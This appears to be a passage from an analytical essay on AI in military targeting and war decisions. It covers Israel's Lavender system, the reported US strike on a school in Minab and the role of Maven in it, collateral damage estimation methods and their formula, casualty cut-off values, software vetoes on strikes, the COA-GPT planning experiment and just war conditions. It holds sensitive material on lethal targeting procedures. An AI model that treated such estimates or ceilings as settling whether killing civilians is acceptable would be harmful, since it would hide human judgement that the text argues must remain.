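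The reported check was far too short to correct the system's errors. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working ordinary hours could get through all 37,000 names in about five weeks. Checking that each target is a man also removes few errors, because most of the people such a system confuses with fighters are likely to be men. In the invented example, suppose all the fighters are men and 1,800 of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people are women. Removing the women from the list would raise the share of fighters from 65 per cent to 69 per cent.

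The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law. Both accounts place a person between the software and the strike but differ over what that person did, and the army has not published records that would settle the question.

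In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had found mistakes in machine translation from Arabic. One Arabic word can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher, and the software had chosen the wrong meaning. He had also found that the only evidence against several people was a spreadsheet in their files titled "finals", which listed at least 1,000 students due to sit an exam. He caught both errors because he read Arabic and happened to look. These are one man's recollections and don't include an error rate, but they suggest that a useful check requires someone to open the file and read it.

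### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range up to nearly 200. Within days, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

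The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. An Associated Press study of satellite images, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also dates the conversion to more than a decade ago. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

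American targeting records were not updated when the building changed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes how an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and, in 2019, recorded them in a tool with no connection to MIDB, the database that the US military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. It isn't clear that the 2019 remarks identified a school. The *New York Times* separately reported that an analyst had thought the building looked like a school and had told one other person.

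MIDB dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but its replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists, so a building with the wrong entry can be missing from the no-strike list and also appear on the target list.

Bloomberg's fullest account of the inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Officials involved in the investigation said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff in earlier conflicts had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how they fitted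 the objectives, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If the officials and Palantir are both right, some people at Central Command were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

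Other checks were missing or weak. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake. American doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but that doesn't show how closely anyone vetted this one.

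### Rival accounts of the cause

In March, well before Bloomberg's account, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who had compiled and reviewed target lists over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

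Albergotti and Bloomberg agree that the original error was human and older than Maven, but they disagree about whether the software helped it go uncorrected. Albergotti describes a review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people who noticed an anomaly would send the target for computer-vision analysis, so software that might have detected the new walls would examine the site only after a person had become suspicious. He therefore makes a good case for using AI to check targets, but he doesn't show that reliance on Maven was harmless. Bloomberg's sources were also closer to the inquiry, although the public can't compare what they said with the report itself.

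Just Security, also writing before Bloomberg's September account, raised the possibility that Maven had passed on the old classification and made it look better supported than it was. At the time, officials thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted tool had caused the error. What the officials later told Bloomberg fits a weaker version of the idea, in which an officer who sees the site among a system's recommendations may assume that the system has compared several sources, when only one outdated entry supports the classification.

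The UN mission gives a different explanation. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports its finding that US forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission concluded that they acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

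A tip about a commander and a stale database entry could both have played a part, but no public source connects them. Officers may have had no doubts about the site if the database was the cause, but if the UN mission is right, they knew of a serious risk and the presumption of civilian status should have stopped them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* agrees with the mission that the missiles were aimed at the school, so its destruction was not a side effect of an attack on the base next door.

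Little new information has emerged since. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections. Draft provisions in both houses of Congress would force its release. David Petraeus, a retired general, said the same month that he believed a person had made the final decision, which EconoTimes presents as his own assessment. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

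### Approving a target without judging it

The Minab target passed through several stages of review, and The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If so, people approved the target at each stage, but none of them made an informed judgement about the building the missiles hit.

Having several reviewers adds little protection when they all depend on the same record. Suppose five people each have an even chance of noticing an error. If each looks at different evidence, the error gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If all five read the same database entry and notice or miss the error together, it gets past them half the time. If the entry wrongly lists a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a military lawyer who relies on it can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on the school.

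This is a serious problem for the division between means and objectives. If the stale-database account is right, nobody needed to hold a bad view about what harm is acceptable. A commander who would never knowingly attack a school could have approved this target, because the rule against attacking schools doesn't help someone who doesn't know the target is a school. Leaving the moral judgement to a person protects civilians only if that person can also find out when the information is wrong.

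Verification seems to have been feasible at Minab. The site was a fixed installation, its conversion was visible in commercial imagery, and planners had days to prepare. Fifty trained analysts could spend an hour on recent images of each of 1,000 targets in two and a half working days. The United States also chose when the attack would begin, so a shortage of time excuses its planners less than it would excuse a crew under fire. Planners might argue that the collapse of negotiations left little time and that a delay would have lost them the element of surprise, but they could still have attacked on time and left any unchecked fixed target until the second day.

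Software could do some of this checking. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing every target with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project of this kind in June. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, though nobody has published how many they caught or missed.

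A wrong flag from such a tool wastes some of an analyst's time or delays an attack, which is usually a much smaller harm than bombing a school. But officers may treat the lack of a flag as proof that somebody has verified the target. Some reportedly assumed this about Maven before the functions existed, and the assumption will be easier to make now that they do. The strike file should therefore show the date of the latest image, who examined it and what that person saw.

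## Weighing expected civilian harm

Attacking a correctly identified target can still be unlawful, because the rule of proportionality forbids excessive civilian harm. Officers sometimes describe applying the rule as a calculation, and software can do parts of that calculation.

### The assessment in five steps

Before bombing the pumping station whose pipeline also feeds a hospital's generators, the attacker has to do roughly five things.

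| Step | At the pumping station | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the civilian harm | How many workers the blast would kill, and how many patients would die without power | Means-ends reasoning, once somebody has decided which harms count |
| Predict the military advantage | How long the tanks would lack fuel, and how much that would help | Both |
| Compare the two | How much a week without fuel matters beside the lives at risk | Judgement about objectives |
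| Decide whether the harm is excessive | Whether this is too much harm for that advantage | Judgement about objectives |
| Look for a less harmful way | A smaller bomb, a night attack, a valve further down the line | Means-ends reasoning, until an alternative costs the attacker something |

Before a program can predict civilian harm, someone has to decide which harms it should count. The treaty rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. A program that counts only people near the explosion would miss a patient who dies ten days after the attack because the generators ran out of fuel.

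Engineers can estimate part of the military advantage by working out how long the fuel supply would stop. The military value of that stoppage depends on the commander's plans, as with the power station.

The law forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, not every attack in which the harm seems to outweigh the advantage. Many military lawyers read "excessive" as a clear imbalance, so two officers who care equally about civilian lives may still disagree about how large the imbalance must be.

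The search for a less harmful way to attack is last in the table, but it should start first. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that attackers must take every precaution they can, both before and while they weigh the expected harm. If attacking at night would spare the workers without any disadvantage to the attacker, the attacker must do so, however valuable the target is.

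### How staff estimate the harm

The military term for unintended harm to civilians and their property is collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how American staff predict it. A later edition is classified, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that the military still teaches the method.

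Staff have to answer five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties do they expect? Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each one they draw a hazard area around the target, using distances based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. If no civilian object lies inside the area, they call the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they go up a level and try to shrink the area by restricting the attack, for example to a particular guided bomb that explodes only once it is underground or inside the target.

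At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person standing in the open has a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. Somebody chose that threshold, and a commander who hears only the word "low" may not know what it is.

Some of the restrictions also shift danger from one group to another. An air-burst shell does less damage to buildings but sends more fragments towards people outside, so choosing it means deciding which group to put at greater risk.

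If analysts can't get a low estimate by the fourth level, they estimate casualties. They look up how many people a building of that type usually holds per 1,000 square feet by day or night, and multiply by the floor area and by a casualty factor that depends on the weapon:

$$N = \frac{A}{1000} \times d \times c$$

Here $A$ is the floor area, $d$ the population density and $c$ the casualty factor. Suppose a block of flats next to the target has 15,000 square feet of floor, the table lists 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1 by day, and the casualty factor is 0.5. The estimate is then 30 casualties at night and about 8 by day. If displaced relatives have moved in and doubled the number of residents, the night figure should be 60, but analysts who rely on the table will still report 30.

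The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present a collateral damage estimate as a precise casualty count. The method leaves out unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. Their manual also says that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets. If analysts mistake a school for a barracks, a good estimate of the harm around a barracks doesn't help.

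An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how wrong an estimate of civilian harm can be. According to Defense Daily, the target was two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb also set off explosives that the Pentagon said Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside.

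Errors like this could help improve the method if someone compared predictions with results. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now works on civilian protection, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures in the 2003 Iraq war and that the military does not compare its predictions with results. A Pentagon spokesman replied that too many things affect civilian casualties to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. That may be true of a tool's overall benefit, but it is still possible to check whether strikes with an estimate of five deaths kill about five people.

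### What AI adds

AI can replace some of these standard tables with recent data. For example, Israeli soldiers told the organisation Breaking the Silence that the army used communications data to estimate whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of an area's residents had left, and attacked some large buildings once the figure reached about 75 per cent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير* recounts this from a report in *Le Monde*.

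Estimating from phone connections how many people remain in a building is better than assuming that everyone is at home, or that everyone obeyed an order to leave. But if 400 people lived in a building, 100 may still be there. A phone that has stopped connecting may belong to somebody who fled or to somebody with no electricity to charge it, and small children don't have phones.

Software could also compare hundreds of combinations of bomb, fuze, angle and hour, which would make the search for a less harmful attack much more thorough. But the search would cover only the kinds of option its designers included. A program that ranks explosives, for example, would not have included bombs filled with concrete. The American general David Deptula had his aircraft drop 500-pound bombs of this kind when Iraqi forces placed missile launchers next to mosques, according to Defense Daily.

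The Pentagon has cut the staff who might check such tools. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025 while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Service members now use Maven and another system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official calling Maven a "better layer of protection" but gives no figures to support the claim.

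The limited evidence available is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, though other changes in the campaign could explain that, and the models were early ones. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the official's claim than it is evidence that AI makes strikes deadlier.

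### The reasonable commander

The law does not specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a radar or a battalion commander. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian injuries and military advantage differently. It proposed using the relative values that a "reasonable military commander" would assign to them.

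Lawyers applying this standard ask what a competent, well-informed commander could have concluded from the information reasonably available before the attack. The number of people who died does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. The general who approved the Mosul strike may therefore have acted lawfully, provided his staff had taken feasible steps to find out who was in the building.

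The standard allows a range of answers, because reasonable commanders can disagree. Software that labels an attack "proportionate" hides that range. If nobody has compared a tool's casualty estimates with actual casualties, it is also doubtful that a commander who relies on those estimates alone is well informed.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) applies the worry about moral deskilling to commanders who let AI guide part of the proportionality assessment. Existing tests of language models would not reveal whether a model could make that assessment for them. For example, a question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark, describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model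 can answer correctly by repeating this rule, without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

### Casualty ceilings

Armed forces have often tried to make the weighing quicker by setting a threshold for expected civilian deaths in advance. In Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, traced the American practice to 7 October 2001, when a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar outside his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer forbade a strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards.

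A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on limits for expected civilian casualties. If the limit was six and a strike was expected to harm four bystanders, a general could go ahead without debating it with the lawyers. The limit in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. By 2011 the military called such a limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

If staff expected a strike to kill more civilians than the cut-off value allowed, the decision went to a higher commander, sometimes the president. The value was not supposed to determine whether the strike was lawful. During much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets, although Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

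The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that the values had at least forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties. Gersten's account suggests that the discussion could be brief. Whenever he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to do what he thought best.

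The reported Israeli limits in Gaza were much higher. Two intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, in the investigation that described Lavender, that early rules had allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that Israel disputed the investigation's account. According to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, the investigation also reported that the army had authorised strikes that could kill more than 100 civilians to reach a top commander. In December 2024 the *New York Times* separately reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

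The best documented case is the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which targeted Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander in a tunnel below. A soldier told the newspaper Haaretz that intelligence staff had expected 250 to 300 civilian casualties and referred the decision to the chief of staff (News, *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings*, 2026). The army replied that it had not expected hundreds of casualties, had replanned the strike several times to reduce harm, and had found more damage than it predicted.

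Other accounts give different figures. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* reports an army estimate of roughly 100 killed or wounded. *Le Monde* counted 126 dead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and the soldier who spoke to Haaretz came to believe that about 250 had died.

The 2026 documentary *NAZA* takes its title from the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. One witness describes an action with an expected toll of 20, and another recalls an approval for 500. *NAZA's allegation of a system*, an opinion piece in Israel National News, objects that such a number leaves out the target's importance and the available alternatives. The objection is correct, but it is weaker for a standing allowance. If officers may accept 15 deaths for any junior operative, someone has judged those deaths acceptable in advance, without knowing what a particular operative was doing.

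These ceilings came from policy, regardless of the software the armies used to find targets. American officials told the journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the law of armed conflict. But in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), she says Israel accepted higher casualties for a mid-ranking target than American military tradition allows.

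### The case against computing the answer

American officials say that people still make the decision. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026). But a commander can make the final decision and still have a machine weigh the expected civilian harm. Several legal scholars think no machine should do this weighing, even to make a recommendation.

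Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Software can add up deaths and the hours an enemy goes without fuel, but it cannot subtract one total from the other until someone decides how many of those hours would justify one death. Some comparisons are still easy. Nearly everyone would agree that killing 200 people to kill one sentry is excessive, and that breaking a window to destroy a missile about to hit a city is not. In cases between these extremes, two officers may disagree, and no measurement would show which of them is right.

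A system trained on decisions about earlier strikes bases its recommendations on how people judged cases that look similar in the data. The commander's case may differ in a way the data do not record, for example because peace talks began that morning. If the officers who made the earlier decisions tolerated too much harm, the system will also recommend strikes that cause too much harm.

Drinkall compared language models by the average and worst expected civilian harm from the strikes they chose, but such scores cannot establish how much harm would be acceptable.

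Dorsey worries that a number will replace the judgement. There are signs of this in the American manual. Its fifth basic question is whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The manual's explanation of the casualty estimate repeats the part about the higher commander but omits the part about excess, although it restates the legal rule shortly afterwards. An officer in a hurry could easily take "below the cut-off" to mean "proportionate". According to Gersten, the numbers were meant from the start to stop lawyers from arguing.

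A ceiling on expected civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. Suppose the ceiling is 10 and each strike is expected to kill 5 civilians. If software raises the number of strikes from 10 a day to 100, expected civilian deaths rise from 50 a day to 500 without any officer having to ask for permission to exceed the ceiling.

### Effort and risk

Casualty estimates also leave out what the attacker was willing to do to protect civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from medieval Catholic thought, a person may perform an act with a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold. The act must be permissible, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one.

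The philosopher Michael Walzer thought that not intending to kill civilians was too easy an excuse for killing them. A pilot who bombs a factory can honestly say that he did not want to hit the houses beside it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer therefore required attackers also to try to reduce the harm they foresee, and to accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

He took an example from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards's unit was throwing bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. The men shouted down before throwing in case there were civilians inside, though this gave any Germans below a chance to shoot first. At one cellar nobody answered two shouts, and they were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She had been sheltering there with her family.

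Walzer holds that two attacks with the same expected death toll can differ morally if the attackers in one gave up some of their own safety to lower it. A planning tool therefore has to include options that put the attacker at greater risk, such as a ground raid or a lower flight, and show how many civilian lives each would save. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the restrictions analysts place on an attack to protect civilians can increase the danger to the mission and to friendly forces.

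Walzer did not ask soldiers to take risks that would doom the operation, but others think he still asked too much. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to its own soldiers comes before its duty to foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Software that scores plans by adding up soldiers' and civilians' deaths has to give them relative weights, and its designers take a side in this dispute whatever weights they choose.

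### The case for writing the weights down

Defenders of computation can reply that commanders already weigh lives against military advantage whenever they approve or refuse a strike. They also do so inconsistently. Without higher approval, one army's rules reportedly allowed no expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, while another's allowed 15 or 20. An individual officer may also accept ten deaths to destroy a radar on Monday, then refuse three for a better target on Thursday after a bad night. Software could show him that Thursday's decision doesn't fit his last twenty and leave him to work out whether the mistake was in that decision or the earlier ones.

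People can also inspect a weight once it is written down. Critics could object to the reported figure of 20 because it was specific enough to examine, unlike an assurance that "we weighed each case carefully." An army may have good reason to keep its limits secret, since an enemy who knew the limit was 20 could keep 21 civilians nearby. Legislators and military lawyers could still review the limits in confidence.

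These replies are good reasons to record weights and check decisions against them, but they don't show that a weight chosen in advance is right for a particular attack.

### Letting software veto but not approve

A more cautious proposal is to let software flag or block attacks but never approve one. This avoids the objection that a machine has decided to kill somebody. It would also let software stop attacks that every reasonable commander would call excessive, while leaving disputed cases to people.

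The proposal assumes that a mistaken veto does little damage. To test this, suppose a mortar crew on the roof of a block of flats is shelling a bus station where 300 people are waiting to leave the city. Software estimates that a strike on the roof would kill 6 residents, and blocks it because the limit is 5. Troops could reach the roof in an hour, but by then the mortar would probably have killed 15 people at the bus station.

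The veto protects the residents but leaves the people at the bus station exposed. Its defenders might say that the enemy would be responsible for those 15 deaths, while the attacker would be responsible for the 6. Many people think this distinction matters a great deal, but it is a moral view about the difference between killing and failing to save. The designers could instead have the software count both groups and lift the block, since 15 is more than 6. The software would then effectively be approving the attack, based partly on a guess about what the mortar crew would do next.

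Strict limits on expected civilian harm may protect civilians during a strike but allow more harm later. In September 2003 Israeli officials learned that Hamas's leaders were meeting in a building in Gaza. Out of concern for civilians on the lower floors, they used a quarter-tonne bomb instead of a heavier one, and the leaders survived, according to Arab 48's *سياسة النيران الإسرائيلية في حرب غزة* (2026). One of them, Mohammed Deif, later helped to plan the attack of 7 October 2023, which nobody could have predicted in 2003. Deptula argues that the American limit of zero prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. But Chris Woods, the founder of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower limits led to less civilian harm. Neither man gave figures.

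The Jabalia strike shows the opposite risk, that a veto can be lifted too easily. According to Common Dreams, a soldier recalled being told that Biari was killing soldiers at that moment, and that concern for the troops led to the approval. Troops are in danger throughout a ground war, so a veto that any danger to them can lift will protect hardly anyone.

Software can be given a much stricter veto over an attack when the veto rests on facts than when it rests on weighing expected harm. If the software finds that a target is on a no-strike list, or that the latest image is four years old, it can block the attack until somebody produces better evidence. If it blocks an attack because the expected harm is too high, it is applying a judgement that people made in advance, so a person must be able to lift the block. That person should be senior to the officer who wants the strike, and should record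 why the harm is not excessive and why a safer method would not work.

Troops or civilians under fire need a faster way to get a strike approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already say that the estimation method does not limit self-defence, and that an estimate should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. At the bus station, an officer on the spot could lift the block because the mortar is firing and nothing else would stop it in time. This exception should not have covered the Jabalia strike merely because Biari commanded men who were fighting. Those targeting him did not know which building he was under, and destroying every building he might have been under put hundreds of residents at risk.

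Officers may treat an attack as approved because a veto-only tool didn't block it, just as they may take the lack of a warning flag as proof that somebody has verified a target. If the tool blocks one strike in fifty, the other forty-nine have only fallen below its limit for expected civilian harm, and commanders still have to weigh the harm in each.

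## Campaign plans and the decision to go to war

A campaign can achieve nothing even if the commander approves only strikes with acceptable civilian harm. Whether the strikes are worth making depends on the campaign plan, and ultimately on whether the government should be fighting. Language models can already draft military plans, and philosophers have begun to ask whether AI should also advise leaders on whether to go to war.

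### How software drafts a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning system they built at the US Army Research Laboratory. It runs on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now old, and they tested it on a river crossing in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A river crossing is much smaller than a campaign, but the example shows each step of the process:

1. Staff type in the mission, which is to cross the river by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective called Lion East.
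2. They describe the terrain, including the coordinates of the four bridges.
3. They supply a list of the 16 friendly and 17 enemy units, with the type and position of each.
4. Standing instructions add extracts from military doctrine and some constraints. Every friendly unit must get one order, either to advance to a point and fight whatever it meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
5. The model writes one or more plans, each with a name, a short explanation and an order for every unit, and the software draws them on a map.
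6. The commander picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary English.
7. Once the commander approves the plan, the software plays it out in the game several times and reports a score and the losses on each side.

COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds, whereas the best earlier AI system had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario. Goecks and Waytowich tested five plans from each version of COA-GPT, ten times each. With two rounds of human comments, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below a human expert's.

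More friendly units were also lost under these plans than under the expert or the earlier AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because each unit followed its opening order to the end, while the expert and the earlier systems could adjust during the battle. The enemy was also unusually easy to plan against, because its ground forces waited in fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

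The Pentagon wants to do something similar for whole theatres of war. In March 2025 it awarded a contract for a programme called Thunderforge to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. According to Drinkall, the software is meant to draft operational plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames, starting with the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

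### Commander's intent and the scoring rule

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Armed forces write it down so that subordinates can improvise sensibly when the plan fails. COA-GPT can receive it through the mission statement and the commander's comments on a draft.

In the experiment, these comments were two fixed instructions. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation with both aviation units. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split most of the other units into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the system produces plans aligned with the commander's intent. But both instructions concern how to fight, so the experiment mostly shows that the model can follow tactical orders, not that it would detect when following an order would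 defeat the operation's purpose.

The scoring rule does not depend on the commander's intent at all. A plan gains 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroys, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and each friendly unit lost:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (\text{crossings} + \text{enemy losses} - \text{retreats} - \text{own losses})$$

Suppose one plan gets all 16 units across, destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 8 friendly units. A second plan also gets all 16 across, but destroys 11 enemy units and loses 2 friendly ones. Both plans score 250. A commander who has to fight again tomorrow would probably prefer the second plan, while one who has to clear the area before enemy reinforcements arrive might prefer the first.

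The published scoring rule gives no points for seizing Lion East, the mission's final objective. It also has no term for civilians, so if the map included a town beside a bridge, a plan that involved shelling the town could score as well as one that involved going around it.

This matters less in COA-GPT than it might elsewhere, because the model drafts its plans from the written mission and the scoring comes after the commander's approval. The earlier systems used reinforcement learning, fighting the battle repeatedly and adjusting their behaviour solely to raise the score. A future tool could combine the two methods, drafting 500 plans, scoring them all and showing the commander the top three. The commander would still choose, but only among plans that did well on somebody else's scoring rule. To avoid this, the commander could set the scoring rule before the software ranks anything, or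 ask for the best plan under each of several rules.

### Routing supplies and choosing a main effort

A campaign's main effort is the task that gets priority for troops, aircraft and ammunition. Suppose an army can retake an occupied province by attacking either through a mountain valley in the north or along the coast in the south. Few people live in the valley, but the advance would be slow and would leave the coastal towns under occupation for another winter. The coastal route is faster but runs through two cities.

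Either attack needs supplies. Software is well suited to planning supply routes because people have already set the objective and mistakes soon show, as with DART's transport schedules. If the software picks a bad route, the trucks arrive late and the next convoy goes another way. Routing usually doesn't involve a judgement about objectives, but it can, for example if the fastest route would fill the only road residents can use to leave a city.

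Software can also help the commander choose the main effort, by estimating how much traffic each road can carry or how long the cities could hold out. These estimates are much less reliable, because the enemy will move its reserves once it sees where the attack is coming. The army also attacks only once, so nobody finds out what the other route would have achieved. Even two generals who accepted the same perfect forecasts could disagree about whether to fight through the cities or leave the coastal towns occupied until spring. The commander has to make that choice, and software can then plan the convoys.

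### The conditions for going to war

Now suppose the government is still deciding whether to fight for the province. Just war theory sets six main conditions, and some depend on prediction much more than others.

A government needs a just cause for war, such as resisting an invasion. Whether it has one depends mostly on what has already happened and whether that is a serious enough wrong to justify war. Prediction matters more when a state wants to strike first because it expects an attack. Better intelligence can also correct a mistaken belief about the present. The United States and its allies justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have.

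Right intention means that the government must actually be fighting for its just cause, rather than using it as cover to seize a neighbour's gas fields. Forecasts cannot give leaders this intention, but a language model could help them hide an unjust aim by drafting a persuasive humanitarian case for the war.

Legitimate authority concerns who may take a country to war. A constitution may give that power to a president or a parliament, and many lawyers think some wars also need UN Security Council approval. Making accurate predictions doesn't give software this authority. But ministers who approved its recommendations without time to question them could lose most of their authority in practice.

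War must also be a last resort, so the government has to predict whether anything else would work. Suppose a model gives sanctions a 30 per cent chance of ending the occupation within a year. Ministers still have to decide whether that chance justifies leaving the people of the province under occupation for another year.

Judging whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success requires a decision about what counts as success as well as a forecast. The model might give an 80 per cent chance of driving the neighbour's army out of the province, a 50 per cent chance of keeping it out for five years, and a 25 per cent chance of a peace treaty. A minister could accurately quote the first figure to support the war or the last to oppose it. Somebody also has to decide how good the odds must be. Many people think that a nation facing extermination may fight against almost any odds.

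Proportionality requires the good a war would achieve to be worth the harm it would do. Unlike the rule for a single attack, it covers the whole war, including dead soldiers, refugees, hunger and any later wars this one causes. Applying it therefore requires the longest forecasts, and then a judgement about whether the province's freedom is worth that much suffering.

### The case for a tragic sensibility

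AI seems to have the most to offer on the conditions that depend on prediction. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that optimism about AI is largely misplaced even for these conditions. He discusses the prospect of success and a newer condition that limited uses of force, such as a single missile strike, should be unlikely to escalate into open war.

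Renic thinks leaders need a "tragic sensibility", which means accepting that foresight is always limited, that uncertainty is permanent, and that unrestrained ambition is dangerous in war. It also means recognising that force can't remedy every injustice and that some injustices can't be remedied at all.

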